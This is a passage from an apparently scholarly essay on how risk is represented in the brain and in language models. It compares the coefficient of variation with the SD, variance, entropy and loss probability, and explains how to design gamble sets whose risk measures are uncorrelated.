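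Under the simple sampling rule, risk sensitivity is not generally proportional to the CV, although Weber and colleagues take the theory to predict that it is. If the SD of each memory is only a fifth of the amount, the animal chooses the sure option 54 per cent of the time at a CV of 0.3, 53 per cent at 0.6 and 51 per cent at 1. Once the payoffs of an even-chance gamble are far apart, memory errors rarely reverse a comparison, so the animal chooses each option about half the time. The theory does guarantee that multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the choice proportions unchanged.

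The theory also does not explain why Drezner-Levy and Shafir's bees strongly preferred the constant option when the variable option was usually empty (86 per cent) but not when it usually gave a tiny reward (49 per cent). If the SD of each memory is half the amount, the sampling rule predicts 79 and 82 per cent. Other sizes of memory error do not produce a gap close to the observed one either.

The theory does better with delays. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002), in *Framing effects and risky decisions in starlings*, note that animals are mostly risk averse when the amount of food varies but risk seeking when the delay before a reward varies. The same memory errors can explain both. An animal that prefers shorter waits takes the option with the shorter remembered delay, so it will choose an even chance of 2 or 8 seconds over a sure 5 seconds 56 per cent of the time. Kacelnik, in *Risk Sensitivity*,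 stresses that the theory does not need the usual assumption that each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. Houston and Wiesner (2020), in *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?*, extend the theory to animals that sometimes confuse their memories, and find that this version accounts for an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik simulated gains and losses with starlings.

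The theory has its own CV, the SD of a memory divided by its mean, which is easy to confuse with the CV of a gamble. The theory's CV is constant and describes how imprecisely an animal remembers a sure amount. Finding that neural responses to larger rewards vary more from trial to trial, in proportion to their size, is evidence of Weber's law, but it does not show that the neurons signal how risky a gamble is.

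### Learning from one reward at a time

The second process is associative learning, in which each reward makes the learner more likely to repeat the choice that led to it. Weber and colleagues simulated a simple rule of this kind for the five pairs of card decks in their experiment. The learner begins with a probability of 0.5 of choosing either deck. If it chooses a deck with probability P and receives x dollars, the probability of choosing that deck again becomes

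1 − (1 − α)ˣ × (1 − P)

Each dollar closes a fraction α of the gap between P and 1. An α of 0.14 best fitted the students' choices. A sure $1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.57, a win of $10 raises it to 0.89, and a payoff of $0 leaves it unchanged.

The table shows how much of the gap an average draw from each deck closes, next to the choices that Weber and colleagues' simulations predict after 20 draws.

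| Sure amount | Gamble | CV | Gap closed by the sure deck | Gap closed by the gamble, on average | Predicted to choose the sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 with probability 0.1 | 3 | 14% | 8% | 69% |
| $3 | $6 with probability 0.5 | 1 | 36% | 30% | 59% |
| $9 | $10 with probability 0.9 | 0.33 | 74% | 70% | 51% |
| $1 | $2 with probability 0.5 | 1 | 14% | 13% | 55% |
| $6 | $12 with probability 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 42% | 61% |

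In the first pair, a win closes 78 per cent of the gap but happens only one time in ten, so the gamble closes 8 per cent per draw on average. The sure deck closes 14 per cent every time. The learner therefore gradually shifts towards the sure deck and has fewer chances to win from the gamble.

The predicted choices correlate at 0.93 with the CV and at only 0.23 with the variance. Yet the learner stores only its current inclination towards each deck, not the SD or EV of a gamble or even past payoffs. The match with the CV is also approximate, because the predictions for the three pairs with a CV of 1 rise with the stakes, from 55 to 61 per cent.

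The rule doesn't fully account for people's choices. It can never predict that fewer than half will choose the sure amount when the EVs are equal, but only 24 per cent of the students chose the sure $9. Weber and colleagues raised the correlation between predicted and actual choices from 0.73 to 0.85 by assuming that some people never see the rare card and always choose the deck that looks better.

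Imprecise memory for amounts should affect choices however someone finds out about a gamble, whereas learning from rewards can affect them only if the person has received rewards. Weber and colleagues think that the two processes usually operate together, which would account for the weaker results with described gambles. The part of the animal evidence that comes from reward learning is therefore no reason to expect a CV code when a language model or a person in a scanner reads the payoffs and probabilities.

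### Logarithmic coding of amounts in people

Human choices can also be insensitive to the scale of the payoffs without any measure of risk. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, assume that people represent an amount of money as its logarithm plus random noise, and that the noise is the same for small and large amounts. People then estimate the amount from this noisy signal and from their expectations about what amounts are likely, and they choose the option with the higher estimated EV. The probability of choosing a prize X with probability p over a sure amount C is

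Φ([ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/β] / (ν√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ν is the SD of the noise. β equals σ²/(σ² + ν²), where σ is the SD of the logarithms of the amounts the person expects to encounter. β is 1 without noise and falls towards zero as the noise grows.

A person is indifferent between a sure amount C and a chance p of winning X when X/C equals (1/p) to the power of 1/β. With β at 0.9 and an even chance of winning, the prize must be 2.16 times the sure amount, although twice the amount would be fair. The ratio is the same whether the sure amount is $10 or $1,000. The person appears risk averse only because noise makes them underestimate the larger amount relative to the smaller one.

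Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 students, who each chose several hundred times between a sure amount and a gamble. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, the prize was one to four times as large, and the probability of winning was always 0.58. How often the students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. After a penalty for extra parameters, a single curve for all six sure amounts fit the choices better than six separate curves, although choices at $31.40 deviated somewhat. The CV was 0.85 in every gamble, so it cannot explain why the students accepted some gambles and rejected others.

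Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk averse, as the model predicts if noise causes both. Khaw and colleagues cite a replication by Garcia and others in which risk aversion also correlated with a separate measure of how imprecisely people represent numbers.

These results do not establish that the brain uses a logarithmic scale, because Weber's law also follows from scalar utility theory, which assumes a linear scale with errors that grow with the amount. *Weber's Law Doesn't Imply Concave Representations or Concave Judgments* (2017) explains that when Fechner derived a logarithmic scale from the law in the nineteenth century, he had to assume that all just noticeable differences feel equally large.

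If a brain or network represents amounts as logarithms at some stage, however, there is another alternative to the CV. A later stage that calculates the ordinary SD of these logarithms will produce something very similar to the CV without dividing by the EV. For an even chance of 40 or 60 points, the SD of the natural logarithms is 0.203 and the CV is 0.2. For even-chance gambles without losses or zero payoffs, the CV determines the SD of the logarithms exactly, so both measures rank any set of such gambles in the same order. Skewed gambles can separate the two measures. A gamble that pays 90 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise 40 has the same CV, 0.4, as one that pays 10 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise 60, but the SD of the logarithms is 0.32 for the first and 0.72 for the second.

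### The CV against a mixture of SD and EV

Even a signal that follows the CV closely may consist of separate signals for SD and EV. The reason is an identity:

log CV = log SD − log EV

A regression that contains log SD and log EV already contains log CV. Adding it as a third predictor makes the predictors perfectly collinear.

SD, EV and CV also can't all be uncorrelated with one another. If log SD and log EV are independent and vary equally, each contributes half of the variation in log CV, which therefore correlates with log SD at 0.71 and with log EV at −0.71. If an experimenter makes CV and SD independent instead, both will correlate with EV.

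In a set of nine gambles that combine SDs of 10, 20 and 40 points with EVs of 50, 100 and 200 points, the CV has a correlation of 0.66 with SD and −0.61 with EV. On a logarithmic scale, the correlations are 0.71 and −0.71. Without logarithms, SD and EV together predict the CV with an R² of 0.81. The VIF is 5.4, so a regression can estimate a separate weight for the CV. However, that weight depends on the difference between the ratio of SD to EV and a weighted sum of the two, and if activity levels off at high payoffs, the resulting curve may look like an effect of the ratio.

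Regressing the activity of a single neuron or unit on log SD and log EV is a stricter test of whether it encodes log CV. If it does, the two weights must be equal in size and opposite in sign. A weight of 1 for log SD and −0.3 for log EV would indicate a mixture. In a risk-averse animal, a neuron that signals how attractive an option is will fire more as EV rises and less as SD rises, so it may look like a neuron that fires less as CV rises.

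This test does not work for a probe that combines many units. If some units encode log SD and others encode log EV, a linear probe can recover log CV perfectly, even if no unit encodes it and no later stage subtracts log EV from log SD. A linear probe could also recover log SD + log EV, which nobody has proposed as a definition of risk, so a second probe trained on this sum is a useful control. If it does as well as the probe for log CV, the network probably just encodes SD and EV.

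The behavioural studies leave the same question open. Weber and colleagues could include both EV and CV in one regression of their data on people because the two were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07 for gains and −0.11 for losses). But they tested CV, SD and variance in separate regressions, so their results do not show how much CV would add to a regression that already included EV and SD.

### Bad choices and bad descriptions of choice

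Cox and Sadiraj's objection that the CV can lead to choosing a dominated gamble also applies when a decision maker weighs the CV against the EV. In *On the Coefficient of Variation as a Criterion for Decision under Risk*, Cox and Sadiraj (2009) examine a rule that values a gamble at u(EV) − b × CV, where u increases with the EV and b is the strength of risk aversion. Suppose that u(EV) equals the EV and b is 9. An even chance of 2 or 4 has an EV of 3 and a CV of 1/3, so its value is 3 − 3 = 0. An even chance of 2 or 6 has an EV of 4 and a CV of 1/2, so its value is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. The rule favours the first gamble, although the second never pays less and may pay more.

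In this example, the rule fails whenever b is above 6. With the SD instead of the CV, it fails in the same way whenever b is above 1, and with variance, whenever b is above 1/3. Cox and Sadiraj prove that for any positive b, the CV rule fails for some pair of gambles.

They then tested whether people make such mistakes. Sixty-six students made two choices for real money:

| Option | Payoffs | EV | CV |
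|---|---|---|---|
| C | $10.50 for sure | $10.50 | 0 |
| D | $22 with probability 0.6, otherwise $0 | $13.20 | 0.82 |
| J | $20 with probability 0.05, otherwise $10 | $10.50 | 0.21 |
| K | $74 with probability 0.05, otherwise $10 | $13.20 | 1.06 |

Someone who chooses C over D gives up $2.70 of EV to avoid a CV of 0.82. K's EV is also $2.70 higher than J's, but its CV is 0.85 higher, so under the rule this person should choose J. Thirty-seven students chose C and one was indifferent, but every student chose K.

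This is strong evidence against the rule, but it does not favour SD or variance over the CV. The SD is $10.78 in D and rises by $11.77 from J to K. The variance is 116 in D and rises by 190 from J to K, so both measures predict the same wrong choice. The experiment shows that people do not simply subtract a penalty for spread from the EV when one option is obviously better.

Another experiment tested the CV pattern directly by having fifty students choose between sure amounts and gambles of equal EV, with CVs from 0.21 to 2.5. The share choosing the sure amount had no clear relationship with the CV (rank correlation 0.14, p = 0.79). With only six pairs, this test would miss a moderate relationship, but regressions on the individual choices did not show one either.

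Cox and Sadiraj also reanalysed choices between a sure amount x and an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, with x between 3,000 and 110,000. The SD is always 105, while the CV falls from 0.035 to 0.001 as x rises, so the CV rule predicts fewer choices of the sure amount. The share of participants choosing it instead rose from 41 to 53 per cent. However, these CVs are all very small, and participants received the money only if a later casino bet paid off.

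Participants in all three experiments read the payoffs and probabilities. The CV had already done poorly for such described gambles in Weber and colleagues' own data. Cox and Sadiraj accept that people who learn about options by trial and error may decide differently, so their results do not contradict the findings in bees.

They also do not settle whether brains represent the CV. Dominance is a standard for good choices. Cox and Sadiraj apply it to animals, arguing that an animal should not pass up a gamble that can only increase its fitness. But an animal whose brain represents the CV accurately could still choose K if it noticed that K pays at least as much as J in every case. Conversely, an animal that always chose the gamble with the lower CV might do so by one of the mechanisms above. Choices can show that a particular rule is wrong, but researchers have to look at the activity of a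 brain or network to find out what it represents.

### EVs at or below zero

Animals in foraging experiments never receive a negative amount of food, so their choices cannot show how a CV code would handle losses. As EV approaches zero, such a code would also need a firing rate that grows without limit, which no neuron can produce.

Weber and colleagues reply that people seem to evaluate the gains and losses of a mixed gamble separately and then combine the two evaluations. This avoids dividing by zero. For example, in a bet that wins or loses $100 with equal probability, the gain part is an even chance of $100 or nothing, with a CV of 1, and the loss part has a CV of −1, or 1 in absolute value.

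But for bets with one gain and one loss, this solution removes most of the information. Each part is a fixed-prize gamble, whose CV depends only on the probability of winning or losing. A bet that wins $1,000 or loses $10 therefore has the same two CVs as one that wins $10 or loses $1,000 with the same probabilities. Weber and colleagues also do not say how to combine the two CVs into one measure of risk, so researchers cannot yet test their solution.

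The CV works again for gambles that contain only losses, but the code could follow either the signed CV or its absolute value. A signal that follows the signed CV should change direction when gains become losses, while one that follows the absolute value should stay the same.

Researchers can include gambles with EVs near zero by testing SD/(|EV| + c), where c is a positive constant they estimate from the data. This measure never divides by zero. It approaches the absolute CV when c is small and becomes proportional to the SD when c is very large, so the estimate of c shows which of the two the activity resembles more. However, it is a new measure, and a good fit at an intermediate c would not be evidence for the CV.

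### When to test for the CV

The CV is worth including as a candidate when the EV differs between gambles but stays well away from zero, and no gamble mixes gains and losses.

Two changes to a gamble then distinguish the CV from the SD. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number should leave the response unchanged, and adding a positive constant to them should weaken it. The first result alone is not enough, because entropy does not change either, but entropy also stays the same when a constant is added. Four even-chance gambles are enough to try both:

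| Gamble | EV | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 60 or 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 20 or 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 or 120 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 |

Doubling payoffs of 20 or 60 gives 40 or 120, and adding 40 points to each gives 60 or 100. A response proportional to the CV would stay the same after the doubling and fall by half after the addition.

The gamble of 30 or 50 helps distinguish a CV code from activity that mixes SD and EV. For example, activity that follows SD − 0.5 × EV is 0 for both 20 or 60 and 40 or 120, and −20 for 60 or 100. With only these three gambles, it could be mistaken for a CV code. But it is −10 for 30 or 50, whereas a CV code would respond equally to 30 or 50 and 60 or 100 because they have the same CV.

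## Building gambles that separate the definitions

The four gambles above distinguish the CV from the SD, but they cannot test entropy or loss probability, which do not vary among them. Separating more definitions takes a larger set, which a researcher can build in five steps:

1. List the candidates, including quantities other than risk that could produce the same activity.
2. Give all gambles the same EV, or combine every level of risk with every level of EV.
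3. Write gambles that change one candidate and hold the others constant.
4. Calculate every measure for every gamble, and then all the correlations, including those with measures that nobody plans to test.
5. Add or replace gambles to break the ties that remain, and repeat step 4.

The example below starts with SD, loss probability and entropy as the candidate definitions. It leaves variance for later because variance ranks gambles in the same order as SD.

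### Fixing or balancing the EV

Fixing the expected value across gambles is simpler, but it makes the coefficient of variation proportional to the standard deviation. Balancing the expected value lets it vary while keeping it uncorrelated with risk.

Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, did both. They tested whether a drug that raises dopamine levels changes attitudes to risk, and found no systematic effect. Their first experiment used 252 symmetric gambles with EVs from £3.25 to £8 and variances from 0.47 to 24.05 squared pounds. The correlation between EV and variance was only 0.07. The second experiment kept the EV within five pence of £6 and changed the variance and skewness.

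When participants choose between two gambles, the differences between the options also matter. *Distinct encoding of risk and value in economic choice* describes pairs of gambles that combine ten levels of difference in variance with ten levels of difference in EV.

### Eight gambles with three uncorrelated measures

The EV, variance and skewness determine a gamble with two payoffs completely, as Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider note. Ebert, in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments*, shows how to calculate the gamble from these three numbers. With SD in place of variance, the probability of the higher payoff is

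p = ½ − skewness / (2√(4 + skewness²))

If p is the probability of the higher payoff, the higher payoff is EV + SD × √((1 − p)/p) and the lower one is EV − SD × √(p/(1 − p)). For an EV of 10, an SD of 40 and a skewness of 1.5, p is 0.2 and the payoffs are 90 and −10. Changing the skewness to −1.5 gives a gamble that pays −70 with probability 0.2 and 30 otherwise. Doubling the SD of both gambles gives two more.

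These four gambles, the first half of the table, combine two SDs with two loss probabilities, and all have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The second half also varies entropy by splitting each payoff with a probability of 0.8 into two payoffs, one point below and one point above the original, each with a probability of 0.4.

| Gamble (probabilities in brackets) | SD | Loss probability | Entropy | Range |
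|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70 (0.2), 30 (0.8) | 40 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 100 |
| −10 (0.8), 90 (0.2) | 40 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 100 |
| −150 (0.2), 50 (0.8) | 80 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 200 |
| −30 (0.8), 170 (0.2) | 80 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 200 |
| −70 (0.2), 29 (0.4), 31 (0.4) | 40 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 101 |
| −11 (0.4), −9 (0.4), 90 (0.2) | 40 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 101 |
| −150 (0.2), 49 (0.4), 51 (0.4) | 80 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 201 |
| −31 (0.4), −29 (0.4), 170 (0.2) | 80 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 201 |

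Each combination of SD, loss probability and entropy occurs exactly once. Statisticians call this a factorial design. The three measures are uncorrelated, so each has a VIF of 1 in a regression that contains all three. (The split raises the SD by no more than 0.01 points.)

### What the eight gambles leave tied

The next table adds eight measures not used to build the gambles. Its last column gives the R² from regressing each measure on SD, loss probability and entropy together.

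| Measure | Correlation with SD | With loss probability | With entropy | R² from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| CV | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Range | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Skewness | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Number of payoffs | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected loss | 0.94 | −0.35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Worst payoff | −0.47 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Best payoff | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.92 |

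These gambles can't separate variance from SD because SD has only two levels. The CV is the SD divided by 10. The range of a gamble with two payoffs is its SD times √(4 + skewness²). This multiplier is 2.5 when the skewness is 1.5 or −1.5, and the small splits barely change it.

Expected loss is easy to overlook because it doesn't correlate perfectly with either SD or loss probability. In this set it equals 0.4 × SD − 10 × loss probability. A brain region that followed only expected loss would therefore produce a positive weight for SD and a negative weight for loss probability, and a researcher might conclude that it encodes two kinds of risk.

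Published sets can contain similar ties. In *Risk Taking with Left- and Right-Skewed Lotteries*, Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges (2021) studied how people's willingness to take risks depends on skewness. Their eight gambles all have payoff probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the entropy is always 1.36 bits. The gambles have the same EV and kurtosis, and combine two SDs, €2.77 and €5.55, with four levels of skewness. This is a careful design for studying skewness, but the range is always 2.2 to 2.5 times the SD, so anyone using these gambles to look for a risk code would struggle to tell range from SD.

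Loss probability also correlates at 0.64 with the SD in these gambles. The four gambles with the lower SD are copies of the other four with every payoff moved halfway towards the EV of €2.50. Halving the SD this way removed some losses, turning a loss of €1.83 into a gain of €0.34 and a loss of €2.26 into a gain of €0.12. In the eight-gamble set above, no loss becomes a gain at the lower SD.

### Repairing the ties

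Each row of the next table breaks one tie. Three of the comparisons use gambles without losses, which keeps the CV usable and the loss probability at zero.

| Tie | Gambles to compare | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and SD | 60 or 140 (0.5 each); 10.6 (0.1), 100 (0.8), 189.4 (0.1) | EV 100, SD 40, CV 0.4, skewness 0 | Range from 80 to 179, entropy from 1 to 0.92 |
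| Variance and SD | 99 or 101; 60 or 140; 20 or 180 (0.5 each) | EV 100, entropy 1, skewness 0 | SD of 1, 40 and 80; variance of 1, 1,600 and 6,400 |
| CV and SD | 60 or 140; 160 or 240 (0.5 each) | SD 40, range 80, entropy 1, skewness 0 | EV from 100 to 200, CV from 0.4 to 0.2 |
| Skewness and loss probability | −10 (0.8), 90 (0.2); −38.8 (0.2), 8.8 (0.7), 116 (0.1) | EV 10, SD 40, skewness 1.5 | Loss probability from 0.8 to 0.2, entropy from 0.72 to 1.16, range from 100 to 155 |
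| Entropy and number of payoffs | −70 (0.2), 29 (0.4), 31 (0.4); −70 (0.2), 29.8 (0.75), 33 (0.05) | EV 10, SD 40, loss probability 0.2, three payoffs | Entropy from 1.52 to 0.99 |

**Range.** Activity proportional to the range should more than double from the first gamble to the second, while activity that follows the SD should not change. Entropy falls by 0.08 bits, and the analyst can use the effect of entropy estimated from the eight-gamble set to check whether so small a drop could matter. Kurtosis rises from 1 to 5, so a response to rare, extreme payoffs would look like a response to the range.

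The high EV is necessary. With an EV of 10, the first gamble would pay −30 or 50, and the second would pay −79.4, 10 or 99.4. Their loss probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.1, so the repair would create a new tie.

Adding an SD of 1 to the original SDs of 40 and 80 gives a variance inflation factor (VIF) of about 14 for variance and SD. Adding an SD of 160 instead would separate the two less well, with a VIF of 49, and would require payoffs as extreme as −310 and 330.

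**CV.** The EV has to vary in this comparison, so it helps to add a gamble of 120 or 280. It has the same EV as 160 or 240 but a CV of 0.4, the same as 60 or 140.

When a gamble has only two payoffs, one a gain and one a loss, the loss probability determines the skewness, so separating them requires a third payoff. After choosing probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, one can find the three payoffs by solving three equations, one each for the EV, SD and skewness. The resulting gamble has the same skewness as the gamble that pays −10 or 90, but a different loss probability. It has the same loss probability as the gamble that pays −70 or 30, but a different skewness.

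Doubling the distance of its payoffs from the EV gives a second version with an SD of 80, which pays −87.6, 7.6 or 222. Adding both versions to the eight gambles lowers the correlation between skewness and loss probability from 1 to 0.67, which gives a VIF of 1.8. It also breaks the tie with expected loss, which is 7.8 points in the version with an SD of 40, whereas the formula above would give 14.

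A gamble with a loss probability of 0.8 and negative skewness would lower the correlation further, but it is hard to build. If someone loses four times out of five and the EV is still positive, the gains must be large, which makes the skewness positive. Only adding a very large and very rare loss can make it negative.

**Number of payoffs.** More payoffs mean more segments in a pie chart or more words in a prompt, and activity may respond to either. Holding the number at three reduces the difference in entropy from 0.80 to 0.53 bits, so the standard error of the entropy weight is 1.5 times as large for the same number of observations. Researchers working with language models can also vary the wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) lists many rewordings of one prompt that all keep the same payoffs and probabilities.

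### Separating variance from skewness in the brain

In *Deconstructing risk*, Symmonds and colleagues built 60 gambles by combining ten levels of variance, from 0.1 to 0.7 squared pounds, with six levels of skewness between −1 and 1. Expected value stayed between £1.26 and £1.34, and no gamble involved a loss. Each gamble had between three and nine payoffs, with probabilities in multiples of 0.1 so that very small probabilities would not distort choices. The researchers specified the levels in advance, picked the gambles closest to them, and resampled the set until the number of payoffs was almost uncorrelated with both variance and skewness.

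Twenty-three people in a brain scanner saw each gamble three times as a pie chart, and each time chose between the gamble and a sure 90p, £1.20 or £1.50. They chose the gamble on 85, 58 and 18 per cent of these trials, respectively. Varying the sure amount helped to measure preferences and also to separate choice from variance. If the amount had been constant, people who disliked variance would have rejected mostly the high-variance gambles, and an apparent brain response to variance could have been a response to the choice. The average correlation between choice and variance was −0.009.

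Variance and skewness both affected what people chose. A model that valued gambles by their EV, variance and skewness predicted choices better than models that left out either variance or skewness, and better than expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory. Sixteen people disliked variance. Fifteen disliked positive skewness, meaning they preferred gambles that usually paid a little more than average but occasionally paid much less.

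In the scans, the response to variance was in the right posterior parietal cortex. Activity in the ventral striatum and anterior insula rose with positive skewness, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with negative skewness. No region followed skewness across its whole range. This makes a single code for skewness less likely and suggests that different regions respond to the chance of an unusually good outcome and the chance of an unusually bad one.

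Symmonds and colleagues say they did not try to separate variance, SD and CV, and their gambles could hardly have done so. The EV was almost constant, and if the ten variances were evenly spaced, variance and SD would correlate at 0.99, with a VIF of about 60. Their regression also omitted range and entropy. They suggest that the parietal cortex may represent the spread of payoffs spatially, since it also responds to numerical range, but a spatial representation could encode range just as well as variance.

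Later experiments by members of the same group support the parietal result more clearly than the results for skewness. Wright, Symmonds and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable Influences of Skewness and Valence on Economic Choice and Neural Activity*, scanned 27 people and again found parietal activity that followed variance. Skewness strongly affected choices, with people taking 61 per cent of negatively skewed gambles but 29 per cent of positively skewed ones. However, no region's activity followed skewness except in interaction with the choice a person made.

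Symmonds, Moran and colleagues (2013), in *The chronometry of risk processing in the human cortex*, recorded the magnetic fields from brain activity in 15 people. They found responses to both variance and skewness in posterior parietal and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex within half a second. The brain regions that respond to each measure may therefore be less separate than the first study suggested.

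### Two payoffs or more?

Ebert's result shows that a gamble with only two payoffs can have any combination of EV, variance and skewness, as long as the experimenter can choose both payoffs and the probability freely. Symmonds and colleagues' claim in *Deconstructing risk* that nobody can vary these three moments independently with two payoffs is therefore too strong. The real drawback of two payoffs is that the three moments also fix the range, entropy and loss probability.

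Another option is to use three equally likely payoffs. *Roles of the Different Sub-Regions of the Insular Cortex* describes an experiment by Burke and Tobler in which people learned to associate pictures with sets of three such payoffs. The sets had the same mean and variance but differed in skewness. Each set also had the same number of payoffs and the same entropy, 1.58 bits, so neither can explain a difference in brain activity. The drawback is that skewness can only range from −0.71 to 0.71.

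Limits on the probabilities can also leave gaps in a set. In their second levodopa experiment, Symmonds and colleagues used gambles with a smallest probability of 0.1 and measured skewness without dividing by SD³. Skewness ranged from −38.6 to 38.6 cubed pounds, and variance from 1.7 to 30.9 squared pounds. With that probability limit, skewness divided by SD³ can't exceed 2.67, so a gamble that reaches 38.6 cubed pounds must have a variance of at least 5.9 squared pounds, and the most skewed gambles can't have the lowest variances.

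Variance and skewness nonetheless have a correlation below 0.01 in this set. Positive and negative skewness balance each other, so the correlation can be zero even if higher-variance gambles are more strongly skewed in both directions. A researcher who analyses positive and negative skewness separately should therefore calculate the correlation within each half of the set.

### Hand-built sets against computer search

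Factorial sets are easy to interpret because each comparison between two gambles has a clear meaning. But they grow quickly. Two levels of each of the six measures would require 64 gambles, and many of these would be impossible because no gamble can have an SD greater than half its range.

Gamble sets can also be too small. *Deconstructing risk* criticises an earlier brain-imaging study, *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice*, for using only four gambles, in which skewness overlapped with high variance. With so few gambles, a peculiarity of one gamble can look like an effect of risk.

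Wright and colleagues used a computer to list every gamble with four payoffs between £0 and £24, an EV of £12, and probabilities of at least 0.1 in steps of 0.05. From this list they selected the 100 gambles closest to a grid of ten variances and ten levels of skewness. They then multiplied all payoffs by −1 to get 100 loss gambles, which have the same variances as the gain gambles and match them well in skewness. The loss gambles don't test loss probability separately from EV, because the sign change reverses both.

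A search can also choose the whole set of gambles to keep the correlations between the definitions low. If payoffs are multiples of 10 between −100 and 100 and probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 47,880 gambles with three payoffs. A program can start with a random selection, swap one gamble at a time, and keep the swaps that lower the highest VIF. It may get stuck at a set that no single swap improves, even though much better sets exist. Simulated annealing makes this less likely by sometimes accepting a worse set. *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024) reports that the method often found better designs in less time than a widely used alternative, although the improvement usually levelled off after a while.

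The precision of a measure's weight depends on how much the measure varies as well as on its VIF, as O'Brien's formula shows. A program that minimises only the highest VIF may therefore choose gambles whose entropies are uncorrelated with the other measures but nearly equal. It is better to also set a minimum spread for each measure, or to minimise the standard errors directly.

In *A Note on an Alternative Approach to Experimental Design of Lottery Prospects*, Balcombe and Fraser (2024) use a search for a different purpose, to choose tasks for estimating the parameters of prospect theory from people's choices. Their program generates 5,000 random choice tasks and simulates how people with different preferences would respond. It then drops tasks that add little information to what a more informative task already provides, until 100 remain. In simulations, these 100 were more informative than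 two existing sets of the same size. But the simulations drew preferences from the distribution that the program had used to select the tasks, which favours the new set.

Balcombe and Fraser stress that no design is efficient for every model, and that one model may seem to outperform another only because of the tasks used. Some methods try to avoid this by choosing the next task during the experiment. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) does this with pairs of gambles, selecting them to distinguish four models of risky choice. Such methods need assumptions about how each model produces choices. Correlations between risk measures depend only on the gambles, so a researcher can calculate them exactly before collecting any data.

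A large random set still needs this calculation. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes two sets of 10,000 questions for language models, each a choice between a riskier and a safer gamble, with risk measured by variance. The two gambles have equal EVs in one set and independently drawn EVs in the other. This is a sensible way to measure risk preferences, but if the same rule generates every question, two definitions can be as strongly correlated across 10,000 questions as across ten.

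### Low correlations that depend on one gamble

A search may also reach a low correlation by adding a single extreme gamble. Suppose eight gambles each have an EV of 10 and a loss probability equal to their SD divided by 100. Two have an SD of 20, two have 40, two have 60, and two have 80. SD and loss probability then have a correlation of 1.

A ninth gamble pays about −644 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 44.4. Its SD of 150 is far higher than the others', and its loss probability is far lower. Adding it lowers the correlation between SD and loss probability from 1 to 0, which gives both measures a VIF of 1. Only the ninth gamble provides any information about which measure matters, even though the set is perfect by the usual checks.

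Now suppose a unit's activity equals the SD but levels off at 80, so that it is 80 for the ninth gamble too. A regression on SD and loss probability fits all nine gambles perfectly, with weights of 0.52 for SD and 48 for loss probability. It attributes almost half of the rise in activity across the first eight gambles to loss probability, which has no effect.

The remedy is to remove each gamble in turn and recalculate the VIFs. In the eight-gamble set from the beginning of this section, removing any one gamble raises the VIFs of SD, loss probability and entropy from 1 to no more than about 1.1. If removing one gamble from a set raises the VIFs sharply, the set needs more gambles of that kind with less extreme payoffs.

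## Checking a published gamble set that was built to separate three definitions

Fukunaga and colleagues built five gambles to separate variance, loss probability and the largest possible loss. One gamble has more than eleven times the variance of any other. They found brain activity that rose with variance, and no effect of the other two measures. Whether this is evidence that the brain encodes variance depends on how else that gamble differs from the other four.

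### The experiment

Twenty-five people chose between gambles and sure amounts while in a brain scanner. Each gamble appeared as a pie chart with three payoffs and had an expected value of $30. The real stakes were much smaller, because participants earned a bonus of only $3.69 to $5.76 on top of their hourly pay, and losses could reduce only this bonus.

The researchers adjusted the sure amount separately for each gamble so that participants would choose the gamble about half the time. Rare choices tend to produce more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, so if participants had usually rejected a gamble, the activity when they chose it could have been mistaken for a risk signal. With the adjustment, participants gambled on 50.0 per cent of trials. The adjustment also gave an estimate of each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as attractive as the gamble.

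The encoding model had separate regressors for the variance, loss probability and largest possible loss of the chosen option. Activity rose with variance in the right middle and inferior frontal gyrus and in a medial frontal area that includes the anterior cingulate cortex. The other two regressors had no significant effect anywhere in the brain. A second analysis covered only regions that the group had identified in an earlier study with a different gambling task. The effect of variance was clear in the right insula (p < 0.001) and absent in the left. In the cingulate it was borderline, with a one-tailed p of 0.04, which would not be significant in a two-tailed test.

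Certainty equivalents fell as variance rose, so participants disliked variance. The largest possible loss made no difference. Certainty equivalents rose with loss probability, as if people preferred gambles that lose more often. The extreme gamble may partly explain this. It had the lowest certainty equivalents, and its loss probability of 0.13 is below the average of 0.17, so it tilts the fitted line upwards even if loss probability has no effect. Each of these regressions contained only one measure of risk. When the researchers predicted individual choices instead, variance made people more likely to take the sure amount, and loss probability had no significant effect.

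Decisions were also faster when variance was higher. The article gives a p-value of 0.13 for this, but its t-value of −3.49 with 6.13 degrees of freedom implies about 0.013.

### Reconstructing the gambles

The article leaves the payoffs themselves to its supplement, but it prints several properties of each gamble. The gambles in this table reproduce them:

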